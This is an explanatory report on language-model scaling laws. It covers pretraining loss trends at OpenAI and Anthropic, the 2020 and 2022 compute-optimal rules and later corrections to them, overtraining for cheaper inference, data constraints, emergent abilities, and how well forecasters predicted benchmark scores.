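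GPT-4.5 is good evidence for this account. It was much larger than other models of its time, and its loss was lower, as a scaling law implies. OpenAI then based GPT-5 on a training run that used less compute, and the loss went back up. Some of the fall in loss in early 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level the company had reached a year earlier.

Better methods probably contributed too, and gw's account includes them. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks that gains in compute efficiency, more than growth in compute itself, account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Better methods alone don't easily explain the flat years, because efficiency improved threefold a year or more throughout, by outside estimates. OpenAI probably used those gains to make its models cheaper to train and run, which would not have lowered the loss.

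Nobody outside OpenAI can yet measure how much of the lower loss came from greater compute and how much from better methods. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the record but wanted to see the same graph plotted against training compute instead of date. Greater compute would explain the 2026 models' lower loss if they lay on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but if they lay well below it, OpenAI would have found better methods.

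There are also several ways in which the measurement itself could mislead.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the record may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can cover the same code with fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, which raises the average loss per token even if the model predicts the code equally well. If the new tokenizer needed 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An error of that size would hide more than two years of progress at the early rate. OpenAI made this change in 2024, so it could help explain why the loss looked flat before 2026, but it could not explain the fall that followed unless the company changed tokenizers again.

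OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Because every model was tested on the same code, an unusually hard or easy sample would lower or raise all the scores together and leave the trend much the same. A small sample is a bigger problem if it consists of one kind of code that the newest models were trained on more than earlier models were.

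Ord has raised a version of that objection, which is that recent models train on more code than older ones did, so their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on text in general. Ivanov published some relevant evidence in November 2026, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the loss of 19 publicly downloadable models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and his estimates of how capability relates to loss were similar whichever kind he used.

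That makes Ord's objection less likely to matter but does not rule it out. Ivanov averaged over three datasets of each kind and found that individual datasets did not always agree as well, and OpenAI used only one. He also could not test OpenAI's models, and a company that sharply increased its share of code in early 2026 would produce the kind of break that METR found.

Techkoll reports that two indexes that combine many tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break in 2026, which is a further reason for caution. METR researchers suggest a possible explanation in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. They say models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, so scores can rise while the loss stays the same. If they are right, the break in the loss can be real without appearing in the indexes.

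### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 research and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, published his company's record on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows the loss falling over time at both companies.

According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies measured loss on different data, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable, and a lower loss at one company would not mean a better model.

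Anthropic's curve, measured with a separate test, also appears to accelerate. This counts against attributing the whole break to either OpenAI's decision to delay larger runs or a fault in OpenAI's test. Most plausibly, pretraining sped up somewhat at both companies in 2026, and OpenAI's earlier pause made the change there look much larger. The evidence for a shared acceleration is still thin, because it rests on less than a year of models and on a change at Anthropic that METR describes only tentatively.

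### Predicting from compute and predicting by date

Calling loss predictable can mean that a developer who keeps the same methods and adds compute can forecast the loss. The evidence for this is strong and includes the original fits, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Kaplan still describes loss as a tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, developers have to refit the constants whenever they change the methods, the data or the tokenizer.

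OpenAI's record is evidence against the claim that anyone can predict the loss in a given year. Suppose a forecaster in March 2023 had known that GPT-4's loss was 0.91, that compute usually grew fivefold a year, and that the exponent was 0.050. They would have forecast a loss of about 0.73 for the end of 2025, when GPT-5.2's loss was still close to 0.91. For September 2026 they would have forecast about 0.69, compared with the 0.76 that OpenAI reports for the model behind its mathematical results. Allowing for better methods would have lowered both forecasts and made them less accurate.

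The forecast fails mainly because OpenAI's leading models did not follow the industry's trend in training compute. OpenAI focused instead on reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without lowering its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

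Extending the 2026 line would be risky for the same reason. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate METR measured after February 2026, and nearly three years at the earlier rate. Using a scaling law to judge which is more likely would also require a forecast of how much compute OpenAI will put into pretraining and how quickly its methods will improve.

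## What did the 2022 compute-optimal revision overturn?

DeepMind's 2022 study overturned OpenAI's advice on how to divide training compute between a larger model and more text, so people who had extrapolated model sizes were badly wrong about the following years. The finding that more compute lowers the loss still held, and forecasts of loss from compute needed only new constants. Developers have since moved away from the 2022 advice too, because it ignores the cost of running a model after training.

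### Two rules for spending compute

The trade-off follows from the rule of thumb for training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

With a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the number of parameters has to halve the amount of training text. A very small model doesn't have the capacity to learn enough from the text, and a very large one is trained on too little text to set its parameters well. The loss is lowest at a size in between, and that size grows with the budget.

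Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best size grows as compute to the power 0.73, which leaves the amount of text to grow as compute to the power 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.5. For a budget 100 times larger, the two rules give very different advice:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29 times as many (100^0.73) | 3.5 times as many (100^0.27) | falls to about an eighth |
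| 2022 | 10 times as many (100^0.5) | 10 times as many (100^0.5) | unchanged |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested both rules at a compute budget of 10^21 FLOP. The 2020 rule gave an optimal size of 4.7 billion parameters, and their 2022 rule gave 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The gap between the two sizes widens as compute grows. At Gopher's budget, the 2020 rule gives about 480 billion parameters and the 2022 rule gives about 67 billion.

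### DeepMind's three estimates

DeepMind estimated the 2022 exponents in three ways.

1. The researchers trained models of 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths. At every level of compute they picked the model with the lowest loss, then fitted a line through the winners. The exponent for parameters was 0.50.
2. They fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against model size, the losses for each budget formed a valley, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size. The exponent was 0.49.
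3. They fitted a single formula to all the final losses, which gave an exponent of 0.46.

With N for parameters and D for tokens, the formula is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.339 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.285

The first term is the irreducible loss. The second is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. For Gopher, the second and third terms are about 0.05 and 0.22, so limited text added far more to its loss than limited parameters did. For Chinchilla, they are 0.09 and 0.14. Shrinking the model raised the loss by 0.03, and the additional text lowered it by 0.08.

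### Chinchilla against Gopher

The two models used roughly equal compute, and Chinchilla won clearly.

| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 1.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
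| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 57 MMLU subjects and four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 per cent. Chinchilla beat that score 15 months early without using more compute than Gopher.

Some of the improvement came from changes other than the new split between model size and training text. DeepMind used a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and stored the parameters more precisely during training, and both changes helped in tests on smaller models. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material, although Hoffmann and colleagues thought this was less of a concern for MMLU and BIG-bench. The head-to-head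 test at 10^21 FLOP is cleaner evidence for the rule itself, but on a much smaller scale.

### Why the 2020 exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed OpenAI's different result to its learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and developers usually lower it gradually, which reduces the loss. OpenAI had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all its models. Loss measured early in such a run is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set for that shorter length. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives a similar explanation, that OpenAI extrapolated from unfinished training. But two studies from 2024 found that the schedule explained little of the difference.

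*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the gap to how OpenAI counted parameters. A language model has a set of parameters for every token in its vocabulary, and OpenAI left these out because the trends looked cleaner without them. They are a small share of the parameters in a large model but most of those in a very small one, and OpenAI's smallest models had fewer than a thousand other parameters.

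Pearce and Song fitted a formula for the uncounted parameters, which shows how omitting them distorts the exponent. A model with 100,000 counted parameters has about 2.3 million in total. A model with ten times that total has about 12 million counted parameters, so model size appears to grow 120-fold. If the text also grows tenfold, the true exponent is 0.5 but the apparent one is 0.68. The omission also made small models appear to need less training compute than they did, which pushed the exponent up further.

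"Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws" tested the explanation by generating artificial results from DeepMind's formula, then analysing them over OpenAI's range of model sizes and with OpenAI's way of counting parameters. The exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. In a further test on five tiny trained models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the vocabulary parameters.

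*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) used more than 900 training runs to reproduce OpenAI's result, then corrected one thing at a time. It started from OpenAI's unadjusted exponent of 0.88, which OpenAI had lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update.

| Step, each added to those above | Exponent for parameters |
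|---|---|
| Reproduction of OpenAI's set-up | 0.86 |
| Count the output layer | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 |

The output layer turns the model's internal calculations into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understated the smallest models' compute by about 90 per cent and the largest models' by about 10 per cent.

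Warmup is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was more than some small models should have trained on in total. Small models therefore needed extra text to get through warmup, while larger models did not, so the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly with model size.

The last correction mattered because OpenAI's large batches gave small models only a few hundred updates. The runs in the final row also didn't gradually lower the learning rate, yet their exponent nearly matches DeepMind's, which is strong evidence against DeepMind's own explanation for the discrepancy.

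All these errors shrink as models grow, so they would have affected a study of larger models less. But both 2024 studies recovered an exponent near 0.5 from small models once they had corrected the method, so the 2020 exponent was wrong even for the range OpenAI had measured. Nothing in the graph would have revealed this, because in the reproduction of OpenAI's set-up, a straight line explained 99.8 per cent of the variation in the best model size, as good a fit as in any of the corrected versions.

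### An error in one of DeepMind's fits

DeepMind had also made a mistake, in one of its three methods for estimating the best ratio of training tokens to parameters. The formula it fitted implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although its other two methods pointed to 20, the ratio it used for Chinchilla. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the positions and colours of dots on a published graph, then refitted the formula.

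The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of DeepMind's lead authors later confirmed. DeepMind had also rounded the exponents in print, which alone distorted the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical run. Another sign of trouble was the interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Their corrected formula is:

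L = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51 and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which strengthens DeepMind's main conclusion. Limited model size and limited training text now each add about 0.08 to Chinchilla's loss, close to an ideal balance. The irreducible loss rises from 1.69 to 1.82, so the earlier figure's similarity to OpenAI's 1.7 looks even more like a coincidence.

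*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that the ratio of 20 came from one family of models, one tokenizer and one mixture of text, and that the best ratio for newer models may differ. Researchers are also still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines DeepMind's exponents with OpenAI's way of joining the size and data terms. In one test this cut the error on distant extrapolations about sixfold, but in another it did barely better than DeepMind's version.

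### Oversized models and failed forecasts

The leading models of 2020 to 2022 were far too large for their training data by the 2022 rule. Most were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing on 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed roughly 4 trillion tokens and more than ten times the compute GPT-3 used. By the corrected formula, a model with a good balance of size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

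Dividing a compute budget badly between parameters and training data wasted some of it, but the resulting model was still better than one trained on a much smaller budget. In both formulas the loss falls as compute grows, but they differ in how fast it falls when the developer divides the budget well. Someone in 2020 who forecast only that larger training runs would lower the loss did not need to know the right number of parameters.

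Forecasts of parameter counts were much less accurate. According to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), the largest GPT model grew more than 1,000-fold in the two years to GPT-3 and about tenfold more by GPT-4. If the trend since GPT-3 had continued, the leading models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. From prices and response speeds, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. These are rough guesses because neither company published the figures, but the forecast would still be far too high if they were off by a factor of two or three. Lohn and Musser's assumption that GPT-4 would have 100 times GPT-3's parameters was also about ten times too high, if GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion.

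OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had expected the change. The Decoder reports that in April 2023 he compared the race for more parameters to the earlier race for faster processor clock speeds, which had reached a dead end. The consultancy Omdia, quoted by BizTechReports (2026), estimates that the parameter counts of frontier models have grown only about 5 per cent a year since 2021, after rising more than 100-fold in the previous two years.

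The 2022 rule explains only part of this reversal. Under that rule, model size still grows with the square root of compute, so it predicts slower growth rather than shrinking models. Erdil also points to distillation, synthetic training data, reasoning at answer time and the demand for AI products after ChatGPT, all of which favour smaller models.

Smaller models also became much more capable. Scientific American reports that the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. The 2022 figure must be too high, because Chinchilla passed that score in March 2022 with 70 billion parameters. The reduction was therefore at most about 18-fold rather than 140-fold, but that is still large for two years.

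### Why developers train past the optimum

Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for every token it processes or generates, so a company with many users may spend more on training to get a smaller model.

Under the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, would reach the same loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or about 100 per parameter. Training would take 30 per cent more compute, but the model would then need half as much compute to process each token in use. These savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, equivalent to a billion requests of 2,500 tokens each.

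Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) worked this out in general in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. They found that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than DeepMind's rule recommends. Across the 47 models they trained, quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of extra text at very high ones. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that long training is even more beneficial when a model makes many attempts at each question.

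Developers quickly followed this logic. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in downloadable models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and recent models had reached 20 times DeepMind's ratio. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any given token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide the network into parts and use only a few at a time. Most ratios in the table below come from Epoch AI, and those for Qwen3 and GLM-5 are calculated from their developers' token counts.

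| Model | Release | Training tokens | Per parameter | Per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
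| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 484 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 713 |

Kimi K2's ratio of training tokens to parameters is below DeepMind's if all parameters are counted, and 24 times DeepMind's if only active parameters are. Active parameters are the right number for calculating compute, but DeepMind derived its rule from models that use every parameter for every token, so neither count gives an exact comparison. Llama 3.1-405B, the largest such model in the table, stayed within a factor of two of the 2022 optimum.

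*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) surveyed 257 models and found that smaller ones are much further from the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models with fewer than one billion parameters, 1,040 for those with one to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models had a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

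DeepMind's rule was therefore a good guide to allocating a fixed amount of training compute, but a poor forecast of what developers would build. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had already noted that researchers usually trained smaller models for longer than was efficient, though they attributed this to hardware limits rather than to the cost of serving users.

### Data as the new constraint

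Under the 2020 rule, developers would rarely have run short of training text. The table below applies three rules to a pretraining run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated compute for all of Grok 4's training.

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | about 70 trillion | about 1.2 trillion |
| DeepMind, 2022 (20 tokens per parameter) | about 2 trillion | about 41 trillion |
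| 400 tokens per active parameter, as for DeepSeek-V3 | about 0.5 trillion | about 180 trillion |

The first rule requires only four times as much text as GPT-3 used, but the model would be so large that few companies could afford to run it. The second requires more text than any model in the earlier table used, and the third requires five times as much as Qwen3 used. A forecaster who thinks mainly about chips and money could therefore miss that the supply of text is the first constraint. Hoffmann and colleagues recognised this in 2022 and called for more work on collecting large, high-quality datasets.

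Developers who are short of text can train on it more than once. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* reports experiments in which loss on unseen text kept falling through four passes over the same data. But repeated tokens are not equivalent to fresh ones, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, so a token count that includes repeats overstates how much a model could have learned.

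Better data selection is another option. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses at most 16 billion parameters per token and performs about as well as an earlier DeepSeek model that uses 49 billion. DeepSeek attributes this partly to improved data curation.

Developers can also use compute to generate new text, which Erdil compares to AlphaGo producing its own training games. A shortage of data then raises demand for compute. But a figure for the final training run may leave out the compute used to generate the text, which is the same accounting problem that distorted the 2018 trend.

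## Could anyone predict abilities from compute or loss?

Between 2018 and 2022, nobody had a reliable way to predict what AI systems would be able to do from forecasts of compute or loss. Developers can now use smaller models to predict some of a larger model's test scores, mainly on tasks where the smaller models already succeed some of the time. People who forecast scores without data from smaller models have usually guessed too low.

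### Smooth loss, uneven abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues accepted that loss on a broad range of text falls predictably as language models grow, and that scores on many tasks tend to improve with it. But they described performance on particular tasks as unpredictable, since a score could stay near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply. They worked at Anthropic, and several of them, including Hernandez, Kaplan, Amodei and Clark, had made or promoted the earlier measurements at OpenAI.

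| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions (Gopher) | under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs (a Google model) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

The loss does not indicate the jump in addition accuracy. Under the 2020 formula relating loss to model size, increasing a model from 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters lowers the loss by 16 per cent, and increasing it from 13 billion to 175 billion lowers it by 18 per cent. Addition accuracy rose by less than 10 percentage points over the first step and by 72 over the second.

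This is possible because loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and a single skill affects very few of them. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model assigns to those tokens rises from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. The loss on each of those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.000045. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days.

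They also pointed out that developers may not know what to test. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject. Forecasters can't estimate when an ability will appear if nobody has thought to look for it.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In most of their examples, models did no better than chance until training compute passed some threshold, and much better above it.

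When a score stayed flat as models grew, the reason could be hard to identify. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, later beat chance after training with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute.

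In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. If a task has ten steps, the model must get them all right, and mistakes are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power. A model that is 90 per cent accurate per step succeeds only 35 per cent of the time.

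| Accuracy per step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a 100-question test where each answer requires many correct steps, a model's score would barely rise as its accuracy per step went from 50 to 70 per cent, then rise sharply as that accuracy went from 80 to 95 per cent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they used many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. They then looked at BIG-bench, where researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92 per cent of those reports relied on one of two scoring rules, one giving credit only for an exact match and the other only for ranking the right option first. Google's LaMDA models had seemed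 to improve suddenly on some tasks, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to a rule that used the probability the model gave to the right option.

The two groups disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that small models assigned rising probability to the correct answer while their scores stayed flat. But this did not let them predict the size at which the score would rise sharply. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the reply had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still called the question contested in October 2026.

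The reply only partly helps with forecasting. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to users. Someone could forecast accuracy per step and convert it to that score, but the conversion magnifies errors. If forecast accuracy is 90 per cent per step and actual accuracy is 93 per cent, the predicted success rate on a ten-step task is 35 per cent, while the actual rate is 48 per cent. The forecaster also has to know how many steps the task involves and how accuracy on those steps relates to the overall loss.

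### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Besides its forecast of loss, OpenAI's GPT-4 report includes a successful forecast of test scores, which the company recorded before training finished. It concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then fitted this formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

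−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^−k

C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The left-hand side behaves like a loss, falling smoothly towards zero as the pass rate approaches 100 per cent. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

The method works only for problems that every model used in the fit solves at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It therefore cannot predict abilities that smaller models lack entirely, which are the ones a government would most want to know about in advance.

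OpenAI gave a task called hindsight neglect as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. The model reads about bets in which the good ones won and the bad ones lost, then has to judge a new bet by its odds rather than its result. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), most of the newer models tested on the task answered almost perfectly.

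Later research suggests that HumanEval was one of the easier tasks to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores depend on loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them. On the rest, as loss improved, scores fell, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend or suddenly shot up.

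The set-up also mattered. Scores on a test of common-sense questions changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. One of the two studies included no model larger than a billion parameters, so the proportions could differ for frontier models. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may make more tasks predictable.

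Loss predicts abilities better when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data to equal loss have equal abilities, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. A developer can use this to choose between two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. The finding is less useful for comparing one generation of models with the next, because companies keep changing their data. It also concerns pretraining, so it does not cover the abilities that reinforcement learning adds.

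*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a more flexible method, in which a neural network predicts a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. But the method needs earlier scores, so it cannot forecast a new ability from compute alone.

### How forecasters did

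Other forecasters had no access to the companies' smaller models and relied on public results and judgement. The 2021 forecast for MMLU mentioned earlier came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up on the forecasting platform Hypermind. He also asked for forecasts on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 6.9 per cent.

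| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |

The forecasters had given both results very low probabilities. They had expected the best score on MATH to reach 52 per cent only in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high. Google's Minerva came within two points of 52 per cent on the last day of the contest's first year.

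Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the miss. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without any such limit. The group gave about a three-in-four chance that the score would still be below 50.3 per cent. On a fourth benchmark, however, which used images altered to fool a network, progress was somewhat slower than the contest's forecasters had predicted.

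Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts from a survey with the results at the end of that year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. Forecasts were too low for simple computer tasks (60 per cent, against a result of 72.6) and for the cybersecurity test Cybench (62, against a result of 82).

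Most forecasts for 2026 were too low again. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own from a forecasting panel.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
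| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The public and the superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may also have been too high.

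The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of those in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

He gives two reasons for his low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he had often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test as a small gain, although on the curve that scores usually follow, it is about as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

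### Combining many tests into one index

That curve is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks. A single benchmark measures progress only for a while, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the maximum. Epoch AI borrowed its solution from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores:

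expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, the formula gives these scores:

| Capability | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

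When capability rises in equal steps, the score seems to stall, then rise quickly, then level out. This explains only part of the 2021 failure, because on such a curve, going from 6.9 to 50.3 per cent on MATH requires about four times as much capability gain as going from 6.9 to 12.7 per cent.

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI found that they do. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was nearly as high between tests of different kinds (0.68) as between tests of the same kind (0.79).

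The index still hides differences in specific skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but puts Fable 5.1 ahead on software engineering, 167 to 164. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave real tasks from Epoch AI to six models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

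Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, behind two other models. The best score had risen by at least 16 points in the 14 months since GPT-5, or about 14 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether progress had sped up since 2023. It used the index and three other measures:

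- the length of software task that models complete half the time, as measured by METR
- a combined score from several mathematics tests
- a score from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each predicted the next six months. Every measure except WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

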